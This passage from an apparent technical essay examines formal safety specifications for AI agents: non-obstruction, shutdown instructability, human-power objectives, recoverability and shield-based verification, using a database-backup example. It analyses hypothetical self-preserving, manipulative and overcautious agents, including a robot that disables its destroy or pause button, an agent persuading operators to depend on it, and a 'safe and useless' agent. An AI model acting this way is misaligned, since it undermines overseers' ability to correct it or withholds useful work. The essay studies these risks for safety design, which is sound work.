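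Using many goals matters for recovery because people don't always want a repair. An investigator may want the damaged service left alone as evidence. An agent that repairs it without being asked scores well on reaching the safe set but obstructs the investigator.

Even for the single goal of recovery, the result depends on people's habits, because the test is easier to pass when people can do less on their own. If we apply the test at the damaged state, an agent that interferes with every restore but carries out every repair is non-obstructive before the training, because 0.813 is more than 0.18. After the training, the same agent is obstructive, because 0.579 is less than 0.72.

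Turner's comparison starts earlier, when people decide whether to turn the AI on. If the data would have stayed safe without the agent, the "off" value from that moment is 1, and every agent in the table fails. Anyone who uses the test in a specification therefore has to say when the comparison starts.

### An agent that is safe only for careful people

A critic of non-obstruction argued that it depends too heavily on pol. If a designer assumes that people pursue their goals well, the AI may make people who act well better off while exposing everyone else to arbitrarily bad consequences. It could then blame people for their mistakes after leaving them little room for error.

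In the backup example, suppose the agent replaces the restore command, which worked with probability 0.9, with a menu. The right entry restores the service with probability 0.99, and every other entry loses the data. The menu is an improvement for operators who always pick the right entry, so the agent passes under a model in which operators always choose correctly. But if real operators pick a wrong entry a quarter of the time, they restore the service with probability of only about 0.74. The menu leaves them worse off if they pick a wrong entry more than about 9% of the time.

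Turner replied that he had offered non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want AI systems to be correctable, not as a constraint for an AI to plan under. He added that a correctable AI won't lead to good outcomes either if people pursue their goals badly, but that people's policies are fairly reasonable for the goals that matter in practice. The critic answered that non-obstruction still has to be a constraint of some kind.

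Turner's reply is a fair defence of non-obstruction as an explanation, but it doesn't help someone writing a safety specification, because a specification is a constraint that a developer may train an agent against. His definition also doesn't require the optimistic assumption. If pol includes the mistakes people really make, the menu fails, but the difficulty is then to predict those mistakes.

The critic's second objection concerned the words "no listed goal". Suppose people can't yet tell which of two goals they have. Their present plan achieves 100% of the first goal and 40% of the second. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and much better for the second. Under the strict test, the AI isn't allowed to mention this plan, because doing so would reduce how well the first goal is met by 1%. The two agreed that a small margin, such as requiring each goal to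 keep at least 98% of its "off" value, handles the likely cases.

The critic also considered comparing the AI with people who know everything it knows, so that it would gain nothing by hiding information. He later doubted this too, because it again credits people with abilities they may not have.

### Vigilance, obedience and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) states exactly what people must do for a guarantee of this kind to hold. In its model, the agent acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, the agent decides how to respond, and the person receives a utility U. H = 0 means the person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and any subagents have shut down.

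An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The notation do(H = 0) means that we set the request by hand, so the agent has to obey even in situations where the person would not have made one. The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know,

E[U] < E[U_{S=0}]

where U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant too. Together, the two conditions cover what would happen if the person asked and whether the person would ask.

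An agent could be obedient and keep the person vigilant by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person has no reason to request a shutdown that would harm them. Carey and Everitt therefore add caution, which requires that stopping the agent give the person an expected utility of at least zero (E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0). They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets all three conditions, and they prove that such an agent gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. This holds because the person asks and the agent stops whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and caution makes stopping acceptable on average.

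Their main theorem links this to Turner's idea by showing that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in people's goals and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. One direction follows from the argument just given. For the other, they show that if the agent might ever disobey or let vigilance lapse, some change in people's goals makes either failure arbitrarily harmful. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

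The theorem leaves out caution. This version of non-obstruction compares continuing with shutting down after the agent's first action, so any earlier damage counts on both sides. The backup example shows what this allows. The model lets us choose the zero of utility, so let U be 0.15 if the service ends up safe and −0.85 if the data are lost. Expected utility is then the chance of recovery minus 0.85.

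| Human policy | Agent continues and helps | Agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, before training | 0.023 | −0.67 |
| Predicted, after training | −0.031 | −0.13 |
| Best strategy | 0.14 | 0.05 |

In every row, a vigilant person may leave the agent running, even though it broke the service. The agent fails the test of caution in the first two rows, where people act as predicted, and passes in the third, where they act as well as they can. Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of an agent and a particular human. Here the agent's result depends on which recovery policy we assume people follow.

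They also consider agents that shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, yet always stops at the right time because it has worked out what the user values. This agent becomes obstructive once the user simply wants it to obey. Similarly, an agent that repairs databases without listening to anyone may have an excellent record until somebody wants it to leave a database alone.

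The theorem requires people to be vigilant with probability 1. Whether they are depends on their true values, which the agent may not know. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fail to meet this requirement.

### Measuring what fallible people can achieve

Real people fail by degrees. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model a person as a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning:

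π_h = ν · π⁰ + (1 − ν) · softmax(βQ)

With probability ν, the person follows a default policy π⁰, which represents habits and social norms. Otherwise they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how well they expect that action to serve their goal. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. People in this model also calculate Q cautiously, as if the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment.

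In the backup example, with that caution, Q is 0.6 for Restore and 0 for both Ask and Wait. With β = 5 and no habit or discounting, people choose Restore 91% of the time. If the agent commits to carrying out every repair, Q for Ask rises to 0.99, and people choose Ask 87% of the time.

| | Chance of Restore | Recovery with a helpful agent | Recovery if the agent goes off unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
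| No commitment | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Commitment to repair | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

Heitzig and Potham want robots to make commitments because people can plan better when they know how a robot will respond. The table supports this as long as the commitment holds, but it also shows how an honest promise can leave people dependent on the agent.

They measure a person's power by how many goals that person would achieve in practice:

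W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)²

V(g) is the chance of achieving g if people behave as the model predicts and the robot follows its own policy. Squaring V(g) gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Without having to guess what anyone wants, the robot then favours actions that increase a long-term total of people's power that gives the most weight to those with the least.

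Because V depends on the model of people, more options don't always mean more power. Suppose the robot offers k options, each of which achieves a different goal. A person who wants one of them picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so

W = log₂ [ k · (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))² ]

This is largest at k = e^β − 1, which is about 19 options for β = 3 and about 6 for β = 2. So a robot that offers a few clear ways to restore a service may help more than one that offers a hundred. But a robot that underestimates people's competence would take away options they could have used.

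In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from axioms and take the human policy as given. In one of their examples, people give a robot the wrong order 10% of the time and their discount factor is 0.99. The robot does best by asking for confirmation once, which by their formula raises the discounted chance that people get what they intended from 0.891 to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because people also make mistakes when confirming.

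In a less comforting example, the robot can disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. For most parameter values, it keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives people. If people depend on it heavily enough, it disables the pause button too. The same incentive appeared under the own-policy reading, and it remains here even though the objective is people's power.

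There is little evidence so far that such robots behave well. In the 2025 paper, a robot in a small gridworld learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way. That supports the basic idea, but it is little help in judging whether the model of human behaviour fits real people.

### Changing the people in the forecast

An agent can raise a predicted value by changing the behaviour that the model predicts. After the training, the helpful agent's value is 0.819. If it tells operators that restores are risky and persuades half of those who would have restored to ask for a repair, the probabilities become 0.4 for Restore, 0.5 for Ask and 0.1 for Wait. The value rises to 0.855, and the damaged service counts as recoverable again. The value calculated with the agent off falls from 0.72 to 0.36. The agent can do this without lying, because its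 repair does work more often than a restore.

People adapt to AI predictions. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. For one group, the AI always predicted two boxes, and that group chose a single box less and less often over the rounds. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although it never changed its predictions. Someone who saw only the accuracy could conclude that the AI had learned to predict people. A recovery forecast may come true in the same way if operators learn that everyone expects them to ask the agent.

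Constant help may also reduce people's attention. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a person whose engagement depends on when an AI gives advice. Over 100 steps, the simulated person made correct decisions 85% of the time with constant advice and 77% with none. When the AI withheld advice in familiar situations to keep the person engaged, the rate was 91%. Because these figures come from a simulation, they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is in real teams.

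Forbidding the agent to influence people at all would go too far. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that agents never cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage a shutdown request. An alert that gets people to stop waiting is similarly useful. If everyone in the original forecast who would have waited restores the backup instead, both values rise, from 0.873 to 0.963 with the helpful agent and from 0.18 to 0.27 with the agent off. The persuasion, by contrast, raised one value by lowering the other.

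Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot, though it promotes people's power, might give people false beliefs about one another where true beliefs would lead to worse results for everyone. But if β depends on the state, the robot also has a reason to bring about situations in which people think more clearly.

### Assuming attentive operators

The modeller can produce the same improvement without influencing anybody. Before the training, the agent that interferes with every restore and carries out every repair has a value of 0.813, so it fails. If the modeller assumes that nobody waits and scales up the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1, the value becomes 0.813/0.9, or about 0.903, and the agent passes. This assumption adds more to the value than the agent's interference takes away, even though it looks harmless because waiting is such an obvious mistake.

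Proofs about shutdown can contain a similar assumption. One result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies on a human shutting the system down whenever its expected task utility is negative. The assumption is explicit, so readers can check it against real operators. Anyone who cites the result in a safety case has to show that those operators notice trouble in time, including at night and after months without problems.

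Heitzig and Potham similarly warn that training in their own approach could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. They see a particular risk of wishful thinking in the model of human behaviour.

A modeller can also leave people out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trains an assistant to help a user in gridworlds shared with a bystander, but leaves the bystander's power out of the training objective and measures it only afterwards. Similarly, a recovery forecast could be accurate about a company's engineers but miss that customers, whose records the engineers need, can no longer access their own data.

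### Fixing the human model in advance

One defence against an agent that changes people is to make the prediction before the agent can affect it. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 algorithm does this by computing the human policy before the robot's. They chose this order partly to avoid the technical problems that arise when each policy depends on the other.

Before deployment, a developer could measure how the trained operators behave and use those probabilities in every later calculation. Persuading people to ask for repairs would then leave the calculated value at 0.819, so the agent would gain nothing by making them dependent. But the calculated value with the agent off would also stay at 0.72 while the real value fell to 0.36. The fixed forecast would therefore hide dependence, including any that developed for other reasons, such as operators forgetting a skill they never use.

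Holding the model fixed needn't hold the behaviour fixed, either. Many models are rules for how people respond to a situation, and the agent helps create that situation. For example, the simulator in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) takes a person's first answer and an AI's advice, then predicts the probability that the person changes the answer, and by how much. The rule stays the same while the AI chooses the advice. Heitzig and Potham likewise let people's behaviour depend on the robot's past actions, because those actions affect the present state. If a fixed rule predicts that people accept an offer of help half the time, an agent can still raise its value by making the offer.

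A response rule can at least represent the damage if its state includes people's skills. If "practised" and "out of practice" are separate states, an agent that lets operators lose their skills moves the world into a state with a lower "off" value, which a penalty can take into account. The modeller then has to know how quickly skills fade and how much of the loss the agent caused. A team doing the same work without the agent would provide a comparison, but few companies keep one.

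Measuring people again after deployment corrects an outdated forecast, but if the new figures go into the agent's reward, the agent can again gain reward by persuading people. The developer can instead calculate the reward from the old forecast and use new measurements only to decide whether the agent may stay in service. If the measured figure then fell from 0.72 to 0.36 in unannounced drills with the agent off, the people responsible would learn of it without giving the agent a direct reward for changing it. This separation is incomplete, because keeping only the agents that pass such checks also selects for agents that influence the results.

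## Which policy a safety specification should name

The damaged service in the backup example is recoverable on some readings and not on others, so anyone writing a safety specification has to choose a reading. The table gives each reading's value at the damaged state, with the backups intact.

| Reading | People's choices | Agent's choices | Value | Recoverable at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every-policy | worst | worst | 0 | no |
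| Human-policy, hostile agent | best | worst | 0.60 | no |
| Human-policy, agent off | best | none | 0.90 | yes |
| Some-policy | best | best | 0.99 | yes |
| Own-policy, agent stands aside and repairs | predicted | actual | 0.873 | yes |
| Own-policy, agent interferes and ignores requests | predicted | actual | 0.12 | no |

### Which readings imply which

The first four values rise down the table, and they would do so at any state. Let h stand for a human strategy, α for an agent strategy, and "off" for what an agent does when it is switched off. Writing Pr(α, h) for the probability of reaching the safe set:

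min_{h,α} Pr(α, h) ≤ max_h min_α Pr(α, h) ≤ max_h Pr(off, h) ≤ max_{h,α} Pr(α, h)

At any given threshold, every-policy recoverability implies human-policy recoverability against a hostile agent, which implies human-policy recoverability with the agent off, which implies some-policy recoverability. The first implication holds because if every pair of human and agent strategies recovers the service with at least the threshold probability, any human strategy guarantees that probability against every agent. The second holds because a human strategy that works against every agent also works against one that is off. The third holds because the best human strategy with the agent off is one of the policies considered under the some-policy reading.

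None of these implications holds in reverse. At a threshold of 0.5, people can recover the service from a hostile agent, but some policies fail to recover it. At 0.85, people can recover it only if the agent is off, and at 0.95, only the some-policy reading is satisfied.

The middle step depends on the model allowing a running agent to do nothing. Suppose the modeller leaves out "do nothing" after Ask, so that the agent has to carry out the repair. The value is then 0.99 against a hostile agent but still 0.90 with the agent off. At a threshold of 0.95, people would win against a hostile agent but lose with the agent off.

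The agent's actual policy and the predicted human policy together form a single policy, so the own-policy value always lies between the every-policy and some-policy values. It has no fixed rank among the human readings. The hostile value is 0.60, while the own-policy value is 0.873 with the helpful agent and 0.12 with the obstructive agent. If the people who would have waited restore the backup instead, the own-policy value rises to 0.963, which is higher than the "off" value.

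Part of this disorder comes from people's mistakes. If people always chose Restore, their best strategy against a hostile agent, the own-policy value would be at least 0.60 whatever the agent's policy. A proof about the human winning region is therefore a forecast only if people follow the strategy it relies on.

### Matching the reading to the purpose

Some-policy recoverability suits the early stage of a design, when a developer wants to discard plans that can't be repaired. A design that fails this test also fails all the others. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses this reading for AI guardrails, defining an agent's safe set as the states from which some policy of the AI can avoid a future failure. This is reasonable because the guardrail is built from the safety policy as well as the safe set, so a good policy is available to run. It would be less reasonable if the only agent that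 could recover from a state were uncooperative.

A developer certifying a particular system for release needs the own-policy reading, because customers will experience what the agent and its operators actually do. The certificate should name the agent's version and the source of the human prediction, since changing either can change the result.

If the aim is to keep people in control, the specification should use the human-policy reading. It should assume by default that the agent is hostile, but it can assume the agent is off where operators have tested the switch against an agent that resists.

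Every-policy recoverability suits automatic resets, because engineers can require a reset to work whatever anyone does, which they can't require of an operator. But the reset has to exist in the deployed system as well as in the model. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about their reversibility labels, which depend on the deployment supplying backups, recovery commands and a guard against overwriting later work.

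### Combining the agent's policy with people's ability to recover

A developer releasing an agent usually wants two things at once: a forecast of what this agent will do, and assurance that people can repair the damage without its help. The readings can be combined to give both. Let W be the human winning region, the set of states that satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥p[F safe]. The specification is

Pr(α, h)(G W) ≥ 1 − ε

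Here α is the agent's actual policy and h is the predicted behaviour of people while the agent works. The agent must stay, with probability at least 1 − ε, in states from which people could recover. G covers the job until it ends or until people take over a damaged system. The human value already includes the risk that the repair itself fails.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) uses "winning region" for the states from which a player can keep every play safe. W is less strict because it includes damaged states and allows recovery to fail with probability up to 1 − p. The closest precedent is Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield, which lets a learned policy act only while a backup controller could probably take over. In the combined specification, people replace the backup controller.

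It may seem inconsistent to rely on the agent's known policy before the damage and treat the agent as hostile afterwards. But damage is evidence that the developer was wrong about the agent. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of a model in which the agent causes damage in 2% of jobs, and gives a 1% chance to a fault that would cause damage in half of them. After one damaging job, the probability of the fault is

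0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

The developer's doubt has grown twentyfold at the moment when the repair would depend on the agent.

### The two-stage check

The first stage computes W without using the agent's policy. A model checker solves the stochastic game between people and the agent, as it does under the human-policy reading. *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) explains how to merge any number of players into two, the coalition and everyone else. The logic it describes can return the value as well as whether it meets the threshold, so a developer can see how far a state is from passing. The model checker then labels the states in W, as Khakpour and Parker describe for formulas of this kind.

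The second stage fixes the agent's policy and the predicted human policy, which leaves a Markov chain. Let x(s) be the probability of leaving W from state s before the job ends:

x(s) = 1 if s is outside W

x(s) = 0 if the job has ended, or people have taken over, inside W

x(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise

where P(s, s′) is the chain's transition probability. If the chain has loops, x is the smallest solution that is never negative. The agent passes if x is at most ε at the start of the job.

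The stages have to come in this order because if the modeller fixes the agent's policy and the predicted human policy first, no choices remain for the game, and the inner formula measures own-policy recoverability instead. The two stages deliberately use different policies. This feature of nested formulas misled the developer in the earlier loop example, but it causes no trouble here because the inner strategies describe what people could do if they took over and do not predict what the agent will do.

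The separation also keeps the search for a suitable agent manageable. Once the states have labels, finding a policy that maximizes the probability of staying in W is an ordinary MDP problem, so the undecidability of single-policy synthesis doesn't arise.

### Two ways to do the same job

Suppose an agent has one job, such as moving a company's records to a new database, and can use a fast or a cautious method. The threshold p is still 0.85, ε is 0.01, and the first stage assumes a hostile agent. Each method can lead to one damaged state, which for the fast method is the damaged service from the backup example.

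| | Fast | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching its damaged state | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Human value there, hostile agent | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Damaged state in W? | no | yes |
| Chance of leaving W | 0.02 | 0 |
| Result at ε = 0.01 | fails | passes |
| Chance of losing the data in the worst case | 0.008 | 0.0025 |

The cautious method causes two and a half times as many faults, but it passes because people can repair those faults without the agent. The last row shows the chance of damage multiplied by the chance that people's best strategy then fails, and the cautious method does better on this measure too.

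The fast and cautious methods both pass the some-policy test, since the fast method's damaged state has a some-policy value of 0.99 and the cautious method's has at least 0.95. A developer who used that test and then compared fault rates would choose the fast method.

The result depends on the assumption about the agent. With the agent off, the human value of the fast method's damaged state is 0.90, so both methods pass. As calculated earlier, if the agent resists, a switch that works at least five times in six raises that value to at least 0.85. Installing and testing such a switch may be less of a burden than giving up the fast method.

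The combined specification doesn't limit how often an agent causes damage inside W. A careless version of the cautious method that broke the service on every job would still pass, even though it could lose the data in 5% of jobs. A specifier can prevent this by also limiting the worst-case chance of loss. A limit of 0.005 would accept the cautious method and reject the careless version.

ε also has to match the length of the deployment. If an agent does 100 independent jobs and uses the full allowance of 0.01 on each, the chance that it leaves W at least once is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the allowance for each job can be only about 0.0001. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period and requiring new verification before it continues, which would suit a per-job limit.

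### What it costs

The first stage requires solving a stochastic game, and software for this already exists. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) notes that checking formulas such as the one for W essentially reduces to analysing two-player games, for which several algorithms are known. A developer can also reuse W when a new model with no extra moves replaces the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument for their whole approach, saying that developing the specifications and verification methods takes a lot of resources but checking each later system takes far fewer.

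The second stage is harder for a language model, whose policy depends on a long transcript. Baheri and Wei avoid this difficulty with a filter that allows only certain types of tool call in each state. They use logs to compute an upper bound on the chance of harm, which holds with a chosen confidence for every controller restricted by the filter. If "has left W" counts as the harm, their method could enforce the combined specification without analyzing the agent's policy. In their tests, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, the risk per episode would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, though only in the test environments.

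Their model would need one change to its HALT action, which hands control to a person. They assume that HALT always ends the episode safely unless irreversible harm has already happened. In the backup example, handing over the damaged service would succeed with probability at most 0.90, and at most 0.60 if the agent could still interfere. The first stage provides these probabilities, which their assumption omits.

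A simpler filter that judges each step by itself isn't enough to limit total risk. Heck and colleagues discuss a common type, the δ-shield, which blocks an action if it raises the chance of harm by more than a set factor. In one of their examples, such a shield allows two actions that together exceed the permitted risk of 0.1. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds safety information to each state, which keeps the total risk within a strict bound during training and afterwards.

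*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that runtime monitoring is the only verification approach for LLM agents with a demonstrated production deployment, and that the guarantees from monitoring cover one step or a short horizon. They would not cover a recovery that takes days.

### An agent that does too little

An agent can satisfy the combined specification by never starting the job. Similarly, Baheri and Wei prove that their filter's bound on harm is zero if HALT is the only permitted action. They call this filter "safe and useless". Their algorithm removes one action at a time, preferring those that reduce the risk most for the least loss of useful work. They measure useful work by how often a policy that pursues the task takes each action, because otherwise the algorithm could make the starting state safe with the least measured loss by preventing the agent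 from leaving it.

Blocking dangerous actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes safely, either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports one study of agents that carry out transactions, where intercepting most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Two benchmarks from 2025–2026 showed a similar pattern. A specification should therefore include a requirement to finish, such as P≥0.9[F done], and the developer should check it on the agent and filter together.

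Stopping can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave neither the old copy nor the new one complete. The second stage has to treat "stopped halfway" as a state like any other, and that state may lie outside W.

Having a threshold gives some protection against excessive caution. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimise further. Once an agent's chance of leaving W is below ε, it gains nothing under this specification by slowing the job further. If the developer instead rewarded every increase in people's chance of recovery, an agent could keep giving up useful work for tiny gains.

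### Which human strategies count

The human value of 0.95 in the cautious method's damaged state may depend on a plan no team could follow. Suppose the cautious method produces so many kinds of fault that the best plan people can remember succeeds only 80% of the time, while the fast method's damage still needs a single restore. The cautious method would then leave W with probability 0.05, and the fast method with probability 0.02 as before. Both would fail at ε = 0.01, and only the fast method would pass at ε = 0.03. So the choice of strategies can reverse the comparison.

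A specification should therefore name the set of human strategies, K, as well as the thresholds. The order of the readings stays the same under this restriction if both human readings use the same K. At one extreme, K contains only the predicted human policy, and the hostile value of the damaged service falls from 0.60 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That is a good estimate of how an unprepared team would do against a hostile agent, but a specification that used this K would reject almost any agent until the team had trained.

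A guarantee that depends on people's actions can include that condition explicitly. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) proves that a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state if the human uses one of a listed set of backup actions. For a database team, the list would be the recovery plan, and the guarantee would no longer hold if operators departed from it. A summary for managers could easily omit this condition, and they might then assume that the proof covers whatever the operators do.

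### What the model leaves out

Both stages assume that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for the chance that it is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most η at each of n steps, a property proved in the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − η)^n. For a job of 100 tool calls and η = 0.001, that is about 0.905. An ε of 0.01 would mean little in that case, because the chance of a model error could be as high as 0.095, almost ten times ε.

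Missing information about the past has a similar effect. The model may treat two histories as one state even though their next-state probabilities differ by up to η, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Baheri and Wei show that the bound on harm then rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.001, the increase over a job of 20 calls can reach 0.01, which is the whole allowance.

No such correction exists for an outcome that the modeller didn't list. Baheri and Wei state that adding impossible outcomes to a tool call's list is always safe, while omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee. In a file-system test with a hazard that never appeared in the logs, their filter stayed sound, whereas a method that relied on the logged frequencies certified the system as safe and failed. The filter depends on an engineer listing what each call can do. At PocketOS, somebody would have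 had to list the loss of the backups as an outcome of deleting the volume.

The specification itself also has a gap. A state in the safe set belongs to W automatically, because recovery has already succeeded there. An agent can therefore delete the backups while the service is running and remain in W. The second stage detects this only if something in the model can still damage the service before the job ends. The specifier can close this gap by counting the service as safe only while it has a working backup that the agent can't alter.

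### What guaranteed-safe AI documents specify

The proposals for guaranteed-safe AI contain most of the parts of such a specification, but they don't settle whose choices a recovery requirement should cover. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible specification language. They formally define a specification as a function ψ(π, m) that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI policy π and a world model m. For the agent, this matches the own-policy reading.

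They suggest checking a whole class of possible human behaviours. That combination is very strict when applied to recovery. Even with the agent that always stands aside and repairs, the damaged service has a value of 0, because one possible human behaviour is to wait. If the class contains only Restore and Ask, the value is 0.9. They also want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the main system to a safe state, which resembles recovery under a named backup controller.

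*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on similar lines. The programme includes a backup policy for cases where the main policy fails verification, and a search for the worst way to resolve whatever the model leaves open. One example specification limits the chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Ammann, May 2026) keeps the comparison with doing nothing and describes certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. Comparing outcomes with those of inaction helps establish what the agent caused, but it doesn't determine who has to be able to repair it.

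The combined specification would fit Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, since a verifier can compute W from the world model and then score the agent's policy. But their world model would need more detail. For each state and AI action, it returns a set of possible probability distributions without recording who or what selects among them. To solve the game, the verifier must distinguish the choices made by people, who try to recover, from those made by nature or the agent.

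Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and wants AI to help people write and audit both. Recovery requirements need a close audit because, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found, automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, P≥0.85[F safe] and ¬P<0.85[F safe] are both well-formed translations of "the service is recoverable", but the damaged service fails the first and passes the second.
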